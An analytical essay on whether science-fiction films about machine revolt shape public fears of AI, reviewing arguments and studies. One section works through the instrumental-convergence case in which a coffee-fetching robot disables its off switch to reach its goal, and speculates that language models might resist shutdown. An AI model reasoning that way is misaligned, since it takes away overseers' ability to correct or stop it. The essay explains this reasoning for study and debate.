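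If Yudkowsky is right, reminding people of *The Terminator* just before asking them about AI should raise their estimate of the danger, and the effect should fade as the reminder does. The effect should also be larger for robot armies than for dangers that no famous film depicts. Somebody who knows only the poster might be affected as much as a fan, in which case a survey comparing fans with everyone else would miss the effect. But Yudkowsky's evidence is his own conversations, and he doesn't report testing any of these predictions.

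### What a plot can't tell anyone about probability

Yudkowsky objects more broadly to using films as evidence at all. *Generalization from fictional evidence*, an entry on LessWrong, the discussion site he founded, defines the mistake as drawing conclusions about the real world from statements invented for fiction, and dates his term for it to a 2003 talk.

Writers choose events because they are entertaining. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asks when anyone last saw a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, with no warning and nothing to replace it. That may be much more probable than heroes beating an army of robots, but it would be dull to watch. Even a screenwriter who cared only about accuracy would have to choose one thing for Skynet to do next, while a forecaster could say "I don't know". Yudkowsky parodies a story that keeps the forecaster's uncertainty by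 giving its hero a weapon that is a titanium sword with 30% probability and an iron crowbar with 20%.

A plot with many steps can therefore feel much likelier than it is. Take a simplified *Terminator 2*:

1. A government gives an AI system control of its nuclear weapons.
2. The system develops aims that nobody intended.
3. Its operators notice and try to switch it off.
4. It stops them.
5. It launches the missiles.
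6. Enough people survive to fight back.

Suppose each of the six steps has a 70% chance of happening once the earlier ones have. No single step would seem far-fetched to the audience, but the chance of all six happening is about 12% (0.7⁶). If each step has a 50% chance, the chance of all six is under 2%.

Each added detail makes a story less probable but easier to picture, and people tend to judge how likely a story is by how easily they can picture it. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year, and asked another group how likely it was that there would be both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although both events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone.

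The 12% is the chance of only one route to an AI disaster. There could be many others, most of them poorly suited to film, and each would add to the total risk. Someone who thinks only about Skynet could easily overestimate the chance of that route and underestimate the total.

This narrowing worries Yudkowsky more than any single wrong estimate. He supposes that it takes 100 bits of information to specify a future like the one in *The Matrix*. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question and halves the number of possibilities left, so 100 bits pick out one future from 2<sup>100</sup>, a number with 31 digits. Someone with 98 bits of real evidence would have four possible futures left and could sensibly ask whether ours will be like *The Matrix*, but someone who starts with that question has singled out one future without nearly all the evidence needed to do so.

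Yudkowsky complains that journalists used to ask him whether the future would be like *2001* or like *A.I.*, Steven Spielberg's film about a robot child. The conversation then turned to who would win a war between people and machines, and didn't get to how many different kinds of mind somebody could build or how much depends on the way the first ones start out. He admits that he has also argued from fiction. In a discussion of whether connecting brains to computers would make people cleverer, someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel who had such a connection but didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, and then realised that he was defending a fictional character's abilities.

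He seems right that fiction can't supply a probability. It can still be useful for raising a possibility that nobody had considered, provided somebody then looks for evidence.

### Why a frightening film might create demand

David Kirby studies how scientists and film-makers work together, and focuses more on inventions than on fears. Kirby (2010) introduced the term "diegetic prototype" in *The Future Is Now* for an invention shown working inside a film (film scholars call the world of the story the "diegesis"). Inventors often need a working model to win over funders but haven't yet raised the money to build one, whereas a film can show the invention working without fail.

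In Kirby's account, the film shows that the characters need the invention, that it works and that it does no harm. The characters use it without remark, as people use a telephone, so it seems ordinary. Some viewers then want one. In an interview, *Too Much Truth* (Byrne), Kirby calls these inventions "pre-product placements", because the audience can get the product only by supporting its development. If enough people support it, or a few rich people do, somebody builds it. Kirby writes that the scientists and engineers who promote technologies this way hope for a self-fulfilling prophecy.

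By this account, Skynet should be a poor advertisement for AI. Kirby says that people who create diegetic prototypes leave out scenes that make the technology look risky, and in 2025 he still told Cal Poly Magazine that safety is among the things the public needs convincing of. He told Byrne that some frightening films work instead like Dickens's Ghost of Christmas Future, who shows Scrooge a grim future he can still avoid. Those films are meant as self-defeating prophecies, which help prevent what they predict.

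But one of Kirby's own examples, *The Lawnmower Man* (1992), is a horror film in which a man uses virtual reality to try to take over the world's computers. Kirby says the film angered many supporters of virtual reality but still made the public want it. To explain this, the theory must also assume that viewers can blame the villain and still want the device. If so, a machine-revolt film could create demand for the useful things its machine does before it revolts. Plenty of people might want a computer that talks like HAL, even though HAL kills members of the crew.

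If a reassuring film creates demand, and a frightening one creates either demand or caution, the theory fits almost any outcome. It is testable only if someone says beforehand which parts of a film people will want and which they will try to prevent. Kirby also chose his cases to illustrate how the process works, so we can't use them to estimate how often a film shows off an invention that nobody then builds.

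### The charge that people borrowed their fear from films

Some AI researchers think that fear of AI comes largely from films. In *The case for Terminator analogies*, the journalist Matthew Yglesias (2022) discusses a BBC article which suggested that *The Terminator* had done for AI what *Jaws* did for sharks. The article quoted Edward Grefenstette, then at Facebook AI Research, as saying of uncontrollable, all-powerful AI, "that's not going to happen". Yglesias found the article's reasons weak because they mostly amounted to saying that programs that play board games are not dangerous.

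*Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argues that AI systems have no reason to want survival or dominance, however intelligent they are, because they did not evolve as animals did. Animals want to survive, and some want to dominate others, because evolution favoured ancestors that did. On this view, people who expect an intelligent machine to want power are attributing an ape's motives to it, as films do.

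The best form of the charge is that the needs of cinema would have made audiences fear AI whether or not the danger was real, so governments shouldn't pass laws based on that fear. This doesn't depend on the idea being false because it is in a film. *Contagion*, a 2011 film about a pandemic, did not make the real pandemic of 2020 any less likely. The charge seems correct, but it answers only the argument that AI must be dangerous because so many people think so, and any other reason for thinking AI is dangerous still needs an answer.

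The other common reply is that serious people gave such reasons long before *The Terminator* came out in 1984. In a 1951 talk, the mathematician Alan Turing said that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip us, and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control systems, warned in 1960 that if we use a machine that acts too fast for us to interfere, we had better be sure that the purpose we give it is the one we really want. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, since designing machines is one of those activities. Those machines could design better ones still, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first machine to surpass people in this way would be the last invention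 they needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

These dates rule out *The Terminator* as the source, but they don't rule out fiction. Turing said the machines would take control in the way described in *Erewhon*. Wiener used the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and can't make it stop. Good remarked that people seldom made his point outside science fiction, adding, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously", and later advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001*. It would be hard to show that any of the three thought of the danger without help from stories. They are still a good reply to the charge, because a reader can check Wiener's or Good's reasoning without knowing where the idea came from.

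### Why almost any goal gives a reason to avoid shutdown

The main answer to Zador and LeCun's argument about instincts is that a machine doesn't need a survival instinct to try to protect itself. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out this answer in 2008, and Bostrom developed it. Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which has a reason to avoid being switched off because it couldn't then fetch the coffee.

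Suppose the robot's only goal is to bring its owner a coffee, and it always chooses the action most likely to succeed. If nobody interferes, it succeeds 90% of the time. Then it learns that there is a 50% chance somebody will switch it off on the way. If it carries on regardless, its chance of success falls to 45%. If it disables its switch first, the lost time lowers its chance only to 85%, so it disables the switch.

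This calculation does not depend on fear, consciousness or a wish to live. The answer is usually the same if the goal is curing malaria or defending a country instead of getting coffee, because very few goals are easier for a machine to achieve while it is switched off. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the general idea that systems with very different goals will find many of the same steps useful. Those steps could also include gaining money, computing power or influence.

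The argument applies only to a system that chooses its actions by their expected results, can take into account that people can switch it off, and has some way of preventing them. If the robot predicts that its owner would catch it tampering and scrap it, leaving the switch alone has the better expected result. If it has already delivered the coffee, it no longer needs to stay on. A designer could try to give it a goal that includes stopping when asked, but a robot with both goals may still look for ways to avoid being asked. Many systems would therefore have a reason to resist being switched off, though a particular system might not act on it. Zador and LeCun are right that intelligence alone doesn't produce a drive to dominate, but a goal and some foresight could be enough to produce resistance.

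A language model might resist shutdown to protect a goal, or because machines usually resist in the shutdown scenes it learned from. Removing stories about rebellious machines from its training text should reduce the resistance a lot if the model is imitating them, and much less if it is working out how to protect a goal.

### The argument over whether AI risk is like *The Terminator*

Some of the people most worried about AI dislike comparisons with *The Terminator* as much as the sceptics do. On a podcast in March 2021, Yglesias asked the journalist Kelsey Piper whether the danger in *Terminator 2* was real. She said AI risk didn't look much like *Terminator*, and that films in which robots develop "a deep loathing for humanity" had damaged the field by making its concerns seem ridiculous. In a 2018 interview with the podcaster Sam Harris, Yudkowsky complained about journalists who put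 a picture of the Terminator on every article, and said that nobody sensible expected computers to spontaneously turn nasty.

The blogger skluug (2022) replied in *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not* that this gets the films wrong, because Skynet never expresses hatred. In the first *Terminator* film it attacks because it sees all people as a threat, and in the second because its operators try to shut it down. HAL kills because it believes that disconnecting it would endanger the mission. Machines do despise humanity in other stories, such as *The Matrix*, where one compares people to a plague.

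skluug is right about the hatred but goes a little too far in calling the plot a case of instrumental convergence. The dialogue in *Terminator 2* says that Skynet becomes self-aware and fights back, and leaves out what it wants to survive *for*. Yglesias, who agrees with the post, has to supply the missing step himself, that Skynet can't achieve its goals if it is dead. A viewer who hasn't heard the coffee argument could just as easily conclude that any machine that wakes up will want to live, which is the belief Zador and LeCun object to.

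Defenders of the comparison have found critics making mistakes about AI risk scenarios as well as the films. An article by the journalist Dylan Matthews argued that an AI disaster would be "creepier" than *The Terminator*, relying partly on a scenario by the researcher Paul Christiano in which AI systems seek influence. Matthews took "influence" to mean persuading people. Christiano replied that he had meant influence of every kind, with control of the military as a central example, and that this part of his scenario was more like *Terminator*. Yglesias also thinks the series gets the politics right. In *Terminator 3*, blowing up one laboratory only delays Skynet, and he expects real sabotage to fail the same way because rival armies would continue the research.

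When skluug's post reached the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people who work on AI risk discuss it, readers raised better objections than the one about hatred. Most of each film is about people fighting robots, so audiences may conclude that the danger lies in robot bodies, or that humanity would have a chance to fight a war. Several readers thought people would lose to a far more intelligent opponent. Another worried that busy engineers and officials might decide that anyone who mentions *Terminator* got the worry from the film. skluug conceded that calling the critics' position "fundamentally dishonest" had been too idealistic, since a busy listener may never get past the first sentence.

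Others found the comparison helpful. One reader said it made the risk feel more real to people, who easily set the time travel aside. He had often repeated that Skynet was nothing like the real concern, but when he finally watched *Terminator 2*, he was embarrassed to find that it wasn't so far off. These were all impressions from conversations, and one participant suggested testing the rival messages on real audiences to see what effect each had.

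## Surveys comparing people who watch science fiction with people who do not

In the United States, people who watch a lot of science fiction seem to like AI more than other people do, the opposite of what we would expect if machine-revolt films made people afraid of it. In March 2020 the polling organisation NORC questioned about 1,900 American adults for researchers at the University of Delaware. According to *Artificial intelligence*, an article on the university's news site, UDaily, 67% of frequent science fiction viewers thought the country should do more to develop AI, against 55% of people who didn't watch the genre. Paul Brewer, one of the researchers, called this "particularly fascinating" because films so often portray AI negatively.

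### How the gap could arise without any film changing a mind

In a hypothetical group of 200 people, 100 love gadgets and 100 don't. Among the gadget lovers, 80% support developing AI, and among the others 40% do. No film has affected anyone's opinion in this group, but gadget lovers are keener on science fiction, so 65 of them watch it often, compared with 35 of the others.

The 100 frequent viewers then include 52 gadget lovers who support AI (80% of 65) and 14 other supporters (40% of 35), or 66% in total. Among the 100 people who don't watch, 28 gadget lovers and 26 others support AI, or 54%. The gap is 12 points, the same as in the real survey.

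The films could even be frightening people. Suppose they have put five of the 100 viewers off AI. Support among viewers is now 61%, still well above 54%, and anyone who looked only at the totals would think science fiction was good for AI's reputation. So the Delaware figures can't show that films make people like AI, or rule out that films scare some people.

This problem is called self-selection. People choose what they watch, and whatever leads them to choose it may also explain their opinions. Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing people who are alike in other ways. In the example, gadget lovers are equally likely to support AI whether or not they watch science fiction, so the gap disappears when researchers compare gadget lovers only with each other. But researchers can make this comparison only if they asked about gadgets.

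### The same people six months later

Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, made this kind of comparison with the March 2020 data. They measured support for AI on a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 4 (strong support) by averaging answers to three questions, on developing AI, funding AI research with public money and banning AI altogether (scored in reverse). They controlled for age, sex, race, education, income, politics, religious attendance and total television viewing, as well as how much people followed technology news, talked about technology, relied on it and deferred to scientists.

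After these adjustments, each step up a four-step scale of science fiction viewing was associated with only 0.04 points more support, which could just about have been chance. The difference between people who hardly ever watched and people who watched nearly every day would be 0.12 points. The 67% and 55% come from a single question, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but this is roughly what we would see if most of the raw gap came from self-selection. However, if science fiction gets people interested in technology news, and the news makes them like AI, then adjusting for news also removes part of the films' effect.

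NORC interviewed 1,205 of the same people again in September and October, which allowed a better test. Brewer and colleagues checked whether people who watched more science fiction in March had changed their minds differently since then. Viewing predicted almost no change, 0.02 points per step, with a margin of error from about −0.04 to +0.08. Even at the top of that range, support among the heaviest viewers would have risen only a quarter of a point relative to the lightest. Following technology news was more clearly linked to growing support, at 0.10 points per step.

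The interviews were only half a year apart, though, and someone whom *Terminator 2* frightened in 1991 would have been equally frightened in both. The result is evidence against a steady drift towards fear or enthusiasm among current viewers, one possible effect of cultivation, but it can't rule out a lasting fear that began in childhood.

The average may also hide opposite effects in different people. Among those who regularly followed technology news, the model predicted a score of 2.89 for keen science fiction viewers and 2.30 for people who didn't watch. Among those who never followed it, the two groups hardly differed. However, science fiction fans who regularly talked about technology with friends, family or colleagues scored lower than fans who never did (1.77 compared with 2.65).

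Brewer and colleagues had expected the pattern for news, because 55% of the AI stories they sampled from that period presented it as progress and 33% as something dangerous or out of control. Favourable news might help viewers to dismiss Skynet and remember the helpful robots. They had not predicted the direction of the pattern for talking about technology, and suggested afterwards that menacing machines are more fun to talk about. This is plausible, but they didn't ask people what they had talked about or which films they had seen. Their coefficients also imply that the large gap between talkative and quiet fans is found among those who hardly ever follow technology news, and is roughly half as big among those who follow it nearly every day. There can't be many people who watch science fiction and discuss technology almost daily but ignore all news about it. Together, the three combinations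 they tested raised the share of variation in later opinions that the model explained from 48.5% to 49.3%.

### Enthusiasm for things that don't exist yet

The link with viewing is stronger for more distant inventions. In February 2024 the survey firm Qualtrics questioned 1,015 American adults, chosen to match the population in age, sex, race, education, income and region. Brewer and Cuddy published the results in the *Journal of Science Communication* in 2025, under the title *Who thinks we'll be uploading minds on terraformed planets?* Respondents rated their support for developing mind uploading (copying a person's mind into a computer, as in *Transcendence*) and terraforming (changing another planet so that people can live there) from 0 to 4, and how likely they thought each was from 0 to 3.

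Each step up the viewing scale was associated with 0.31 points more support for mind uploading, so people who watched nearly every day scored almost a full point higher than those who hardly ever watched. For terraforming, the increase was 0.16 points per step, or about half a point across the whole scale. Brewer and Cuddy also asked viewers how mentally and emotionally absorbed they felt in science fiction, to test the theory of narrative transportation. Each additional point of absorption was associated with 0.20 points more support for terraforming, and with a slightly stronger belief that people would develop both technologies. But absorption did not predict support for mind uploading, which was more strongly linked to viewing than support for terraforming was.

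It is hard to see why immersion should persuade people about planets but not about minds. The measure of immersion is also flawed. The researchers asked only people who watched science fiction at least a few times a month how immersed they felt, and gave everyone else a zero, so the score partly measures whether someone watches the genre at all.

This survey controlled for age, sex, race, education, income, ideology, religion, total viewing and interest in science news. It had no equivalent of the 2020 questions about relying on technology or deferring to scientists, which may be one reason viewing still predicted support. Brewer and Cuddy acknowledge that the influence could run in either direction, though they doubt that many people feel strongly enough about mind uploading to choose their films by it. They are probably right, but self-selection could produce this result even among people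 who had no opinion about mind uploading. Someone who finds futuristic technology exciting might watch *Star Trek* for that reason, and also support mind uploading when first asked about it in a survey.

### Why viewers might favour what the films warn about

Brewer and Cuddy cite other surveys in which science fiction viewers were more favourable to therapeutic cloning, gene editing and robotic space probes. They also list AI, citing the 2022 paper, although that paper's overall estimate for AI was close to zero. Even without AI, the pattern is surprising because science fiction depicts so many disasters.

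Self-selection is the simplest explanation, and it fits the weakening of the AI result after the adjustments. Another is David Kirby's idea that even a frightening film can advertise an invention, as he thinks *The Lawnmower Man* did. Brewer and Cuddy think the same could happen with mind uploading. In one episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, a man keeps copies of people's minds as virtual servants, but in another, two lovers reunite after death in a simulated town, and a viewer who supports mind uploading may well be thinking of them. The survey measured science fiction viewing as a whole, so it can't show which portrayal mattered.

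A survey could separate these explanations. If films advertise particular inventions, people who have seen a film about one should want it more than equally futuristic inventions they haven't seen in films. People who just like the future should be keen on all of them. Viewers support things as different as copying minds and making planets habitable, which looks a little more like general enthusiasm.

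The wording of the questions may matter as much as either explanation. In 2020, some people thought of Alexa or Siri when asked about "AI", and UDaily reports that 63% of people who used such assistants supported developing AI, compared with 51% of people who didn't. A viewer could like these assistants and still fear the machines in films. When researchers ask about machines closer to those in the films, the result can reverse. Young and Carpenter's 2018 study found more reservations about robotics among science fiction viewers, and an earlier national survey of 1,541 Americans, which measured fear of autonomous robots and AI directly, found that exposure to science fiction predicted that fear. But the distinction isn't clear to everyone. Cave and Coughlan's *Scary Robots* reports a British survey in which 42% of people could give a plausible definition of AI, while 25% thought it meant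 robots.

People can also support AI and fear it at the same time. In *Artists or art thieves?*, Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,035 Americans about programs that generate images. Science fiction viewers were more supportive of AI art and more likely to believe that the programs would take jobs. Asking only about support would have missed their concern about jobs.

So the conflict between these surveys and the claim that films frighten people is less direct than it first seems. Duan, Ma'rof and Zaremohzzabieh (2025) reviewed nine studies in *The Influence of Negative Stereotypes in Science Fiction and Fantasy* and concluded that negative portrayals increase fear of AI. Nine studies are few for such a general conclusion, and any that merely compared viewers with other people would have the same problem as the gadget example.

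### What people think of first, and what they believe

In March 2020 Brewer and colleagues also asked all 1,936 people for the first thing that came to mind when they thought about AI. "Robots" was by far the most common kind of answer, given by 554 people. Another 203 named something from science fiction, including 35 who named the Terminator or Skynet, under 2% of the sample.

Answers about danger (13%) were more common than answers about progress (9%), whereas progress is more common than danger in the news. Frequent science fiction viewers were no more likely than others to mention a danger, which is some evidence that films don't explain the difference. These viewers were more likely to mention a fictional machine, but people who mentioned one were no more opposed to AI than anyone else. This fits poorly with Yudkowsky's view that *The Terminator* distorts people's judgement by coming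 easily to mind, but doesn't refute it, because he was talking about estimates of danger rather than support for AI, and a few of the fictional machines people named were friendly, such as Data from *Star Trek*.

Among the dangers that people mentioned, the end of the world or a machine takeover came first, with 56 answers, followed by surveillance with 39 and job losses with 38. A different question that same spring gave nearly the opposite order. Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022), in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, gave 1,222 Americans a list of things and asked which of them AI can do:

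| What AI can do | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Replace human jobs | 51% |
| Run surveillance on people | 44% |
| Take over the world | 19% |
| Feel emotion | 7% |

The order is very different in the films, which are full of takeovers and machines with feelings but hardly ever show an office where software has replaced the accounts department. People's unprompted answers resemble the films somewhat more than their stated beliefs do. That fits Yudkowsky's account better, though the comparison rests on only 133 answers about particular dangers. The data also date from 2020, more than two years before most people had used a chatbot like ChatGPT, and Nader and colleagues asked what AI can do, which isn't quite the same as asking what people fear.

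The researchers asked people where they got their information about AI, but did not compare heavy and light viewers. People who named entertainment were no more likely than others to think AI could take over the world. They were more likely to think it could replace jobs, but so were people who named the news.

The researchers put more weight on whether people thought entertainment portrays AI realistically. Of the 455 who did, 24% believed AI could take over the world, compared with 19% of the 175 who thought the portrayals unrealistic. The researchers treat this as a real difference, but with groups of that size, a gap at least that large would turn up by chance about one time in five. Their test may also have included the many people who gave no clear answer about realism. The differences on other questions were larger. People who found the portrayals realistic were less likely to think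 AI could replace jobs (54% against 69%) and more often optimistic about AI's future.

Nader and colleagues suggest that these people take their picture of AI from films, which show romances and uprisings, while others take theirs from the news, which covers jobs and privacy. The influence could just as well run the other way, since somebody who already expects AI to become very powerful will find films about very powerful AI more realistic. The study did not control for age, sex or education, all of which were also associated with optimism.

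Audiences don't all see a film about hostile machines as a negative portrayal of AI. Only 35% of respondents called the portrayal of AI in the *Terminator* films negative, while 16% called it positive and 40% said it was a mix. Perhaps those who saw something positive were remembering the robot that protects a boy in the second film.

### Comparing countries

Opinion of AI differs far more between countries than between people who watch science fiction and people who do not. Rice and Wu, in *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence*, analysed a Pew Research Center survey of 32,330 adults in 20 economies. The share who thought AI was good for society ranged from 43.4% to 84.5% across those economies.

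Stories may explain some of this, but their effect is hard to separate from other differences between countries. Japanese children grew up with Astro Boy, a heroic robot in comics and cartoons, while American children grew up with the Terminator. But countries also differ in the influences Rice and Wu examined, such as age, education, religion, trust in institutions, science news and support for science. Because American films sell tickets nearly everywhere, there may also be no country left where hardly anyone has heard of the Terminator.

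## Experiments on viewers and readers

Researchers can avoid self-selection by randomly assigning people to see a film, read a story or get a reminder. Only a few experiments come close to testing machine-revolt films this way, and the one most directly about killer robots didn't show anyone a film.

### A name and a list of films

Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, studied the debate over autonomous weapons, which can attack people without a human making the decision. Campaigners for a ban call them "killer robots", and journalists often illustrate the subject with a Terminator. Supporters of the weapons call this scaremongering and say the public's fear comes from films. Young and Carpenter pointed out that both sides were guessing about how the public reacts.

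In an experiment published in 2018, researchers asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans what they thought of autonomous weapons and which films and series they had seen from a list of popular titles, several of them about killer robots. They randomly assigned some people to read about "killer robots" and others to read a neutral term. Separately, a random half of the sample answered the film questions first, to put the films in their minds before the weapons questions, and the other half answered them afterwards. The researchers reported on Good Authority, a website where political scientists write about current events, that neither change made a significant difference to the sample as a whole.

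A questionnaire from UMass (2013) shows how the change of name worked. Some respondents read that non-profit groups had launched "a campaign to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons", and others that they had launched the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots". Everyone then read that the campaign wanted a treaty requiring human involvement in all decisions to kill. Overall, 53% supported the campaign, 19% opposed it and 28% weren't sure. Carpenter concluded at the time that people are afraid of killer robots because the robots are frightening, whatever anyone calls them. She thought the name did affect how the press covered the campaign. (She also interviewed the campaigners themselves, for *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*.)

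This is good evidence that the slogan did not produce the opposition, but weaker evidence that it has no effect. If about 500 people read each version, a gap of up to six percentage points could easily arise by chance, so the survey could have missed a smaller effect. Both versions also described machines that kill without human involvement, which may make many people think of the Terminator even without the word "robot".

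Young and Carpenter did find that people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons than other people, and even more opposed if they had answered the film questions first.

Fans may be more opposed for reasons unrelated to the films, since nobody assigned people to spend years watching science fiction. But their stronger reaction when they had just gone through the list is probably an effect of the reminder, because the order of the questions was random for fans too. I would still want to see this result repeated, since fans were a small part of the sample and small groups produce striking results by chance more often than large ones.

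A reminder could affect fans strongly and still have no detectable effect in the whole sample. If 100 of the 1,000 people were fans, and the reminder raised opposition among them by 20 percentage points, opposition in the whole sample would rise by only two points, which a survey of this size can't distinguish from zero.

The reminder also comes closest to testing Yudkowsky's view that *The Terminator* distorts people's judgement by coming easily to mind. If he is right, people who know the film only slightly should also have reacted to the reminder, but they didn't noticeably. He could still be right if the question about weapons had already made nearly everyone think of the Terminator, since the list of films would then have added nothing new. However, when Young and Carpenter let people explain their opinions in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. Most gave moral objections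 or practical worries about handing such decisions to machines.

Young and Carpenter take this to mean that opposition comes mainly from legitimate fears about the weapons, but their experiment can't show where those fears came from. Someone who saw *The Terminator* at twelve and now objects on principle to machines that kill would look the same in their data as someone who reached that principle by reading about the laws of war.

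### A whole film about a friendly robot

The psychologist Markus Appel and his colleagues showed people a full-length robot film, but one very different from *The Terminator*. In *Robot & Frank* (2012), an ageing jewel thief who is losing his memory receives a robot carer and teaches it to help him with burglaries. Near the end, the robot argues for its own shutdown, telling him to erase its memory because the police could use it as evidence.

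In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 65 students to watch either this film or *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another science fiction film from the same summer, which has no robot and is about journalists who interview a man building a time machine. The students answered the same questions straight after the film and again about two weeks later. The researchers excluded anyone who already knew of either film or skipped the second round, which left 56 people.

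The researchers expected a chain of effects. The robot film would give people a clearer idea of what a service robot is, a clearer idea would make such robots seem to fit their own lives and principles, and they would then be more willing to use one. The measures all ran from 1 to 5:

| What the researchers measured | Difference after the robot film | Difference two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| How clear an idea people had of service robots | +1.00 | +0.97 |
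| How willing people were to use or buy one | +0.16 | +0.12 |

The film clearly affected the first measure. The differences in willingness have a margin of error of about half a point, so there is no good evidence that the film made anyone want a robot, on the day or later.

The paper concludes that science fiction leads to greater acceptance of future technologies, but this claim relies on an indirect effect. The film raised clarity by 1.00 points. Each extra point of clarity went with 0.38 points more on the measure of how well robots fitted a person's life, and each extra point on that measure went with 0.79 points more willingness. Multiplying the three numbers gives an indirect effect of 0.30, which was statistically significant.

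But the film could also affect willingness outside this chain, and the paper's figures for the other routes add up to about −0.14. Most of that arises because, among people with equally clear ideas about robots, those who had watched *Robot & Frank* felt that robots fitted their lives slightly less well than the others did. That difference may be chance, but it still counts towards the total effect, which is 0.30 minus 0.14, the 0.16 in the table.

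Besides, only the first link in the chain comes from the random assignment. The other two are ordinary correlations, with the same weakness as the surveys of science fiction viewers, since somebody who already likes robots may find them easier to imagine and to want. The last link is also nearly circular. One measure was whether people thought using robots to support old people was in line with their principles, and the other covered things like whether they would use a free robot for a relative who needed care, so it isn't surprising that the answers were closely related (a correlation of 0.82).

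Even the full-point difference in clarity is less impressive than it sounds, because one question was whether people could name several chores a robot could do for the elderly, and half of them had just spent an hour and a half watching a robot look after an old man. But the difference had hardly shrunk two weeks later. A single film can apparently give people a lasting picture of a machine without changing whether they want one. Similarly, in Brewer and colleagues' survey, people who thought first of a fictional machine were no more opposed to AI than anyone else.

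Appel and colleagues offer two explanations for the missing overall effect. A clearer idea of a robot may attract some people and put others off, or 56 people may have been too few. The second is certainly possible, since the study would have needed roughly a thousand viewers to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as 0.16 points.

The experiment also tested narrative transportation, the idea that a story is more persuasive when it absorbs people. Viewers rated both films about 5.2 out of 7 for absorption, and the more absorbed viewers didn't respond differently from the rest. With so few participants, this is only slight evidence against the theory.

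Other experiments that Appel and colleagues describe suggest that science fiction can change people's impressions, though perhaps less than other fiction does. In one, people who read a short story about a robot found the robot less eerie than people who read a leaflet about it. In another, David Rapp and his colleagues put information into stories and then asked readers factual questions about the real world. Readers used information from fantastic stories in their answers, but less than information from stories with everyday settings. If films work the same way, viewers would rely less on what a film about a time-travelling robot told them about computers, true or false, than on what they learned from a film with an everyday setting.

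These findings all concern stories in which the robot is harmless or the subject is something else. Appel and colleagues acknowledge that a story in which human arrogance produces a dangerous technology might have made people less willing to use robots. Most machine-revolt plots fit that description fairly well, so the result for *Robot & Frank* can't be assumed to apply to them.

### Stories in which violence is the right answer

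Dystopian fiction has the clearest effect on people's attitudes, though it changes their views on political action rather than making them more afraid. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) reports three experiments in which dystopian stories consistently made people more willing to say that radical political action, especially violent action, can be justified. Jones and Paris also tested whether the stories make audiences trust politics less and feel less able to influence it, as people usually expect, and found no evidence that they do.

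The stories Jones and Paris studied were not mainly about AI. In *The Hunger Games*, the best-known example of the kind, a human dictatorship with advanced technology forces teenagers to kill each other on television, and the heroine ends up fighting in a revolution against it.

*Terminator 2* justifies violence in a similar way. Miles Dyson has done nothing illegal, yet the film clearly presents it as right when he and Sarah Connor blow up his employer's laboratory. In *Transcendence*, the government ends up siding with the extremists. If Jones and Paris's result extends to these films, the concern may be viewers who leave thinking that sabotage is sometimes right, rather than those who leave afraid of computers. None of the surveys of science fiction viewers would have detected this, because they measured support for AI and not what people would be prepared to do about it.

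The result may not carry over to most machine-revolt films, because the violence in them is against machines, and destroying a robot in self-defense is hardly radical politics. Viewers can approve of HAL's disconnection without approving of hurting anyone. The result would apply most naturally to the smaller number of plots in which the heroes attack the people or companies building the machine. Even then, telling a researcher that violence can be justified is very different from committing it. Sarah also relies on visitors from the future, which no real saboteur can do, so a viewer could approve of her actions and still think they would be wrong for someone who was only guessing.

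The finding about trust suggests that stories about terrible governments do not make people distrust governments, though it was reasonable to expect they would. The equally reasonable idea that stories about terrible machines make people distrust machines therefore needs testing too.

### Telling people that a chatbot is manipulative

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab changed people's beliefs about a machine directly, without using a story. Pataranutaporn, Liu, Finn and their colleagues (2023) randomly divided 310 people into three groups and had each person talk to a mental health chatbot for about half an hour (*Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*). They told one group that the chatbot cared about its users, another that it had no motives, and the third that it had malicious intentions and would try to deceive them. These descriptions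 had no connection with how the chatbot worked. Ed Finn had earlier written the newspaper article about the dangers of "killer robot" stories that Young and Carpenter answered on Good Authority.

Half of each group talked to a chatbot based on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. The other half talked to a version of ELIZA, a much simpler program from the 1960s that follows fixed rules and often turns what a person types into a question.

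According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, people who had heard that a chatbot was caring rated its mental health advice more highly. People who thought it was caring also wrote to it more warmly, it answered more warmly, and the tone of the conversation kept improving. The tone worsened when people thought the chatbot was malicious. These effects were stronger with GPT-3 than with ELIZA, which makes sense because a language model tends to answer a suspicious message more coolly.

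This study uses the same design as the classroom experiments that Biggs recommends. Everyone talked to the same machine, so the machine itself can't explain why people who heard different descriptions of it had different conversations. The study is the best experimental evidence that people's expectations can change how a real AI system behaves towards them.

But the chatbot fulfilled the prophecy only loosely, because the prediction was that it would try to deceive its users, and the reported change was a colder tone, which is not deception. Scientific American goes further and suggests that if fiction trains us to expect the worst from AI, we may get exactly that. This could be true, but the experiment didn't include any fiction. For the claim to hold, a film would also have to create that expectation strongly enough that a viewer still had it years later when using a chatbot.

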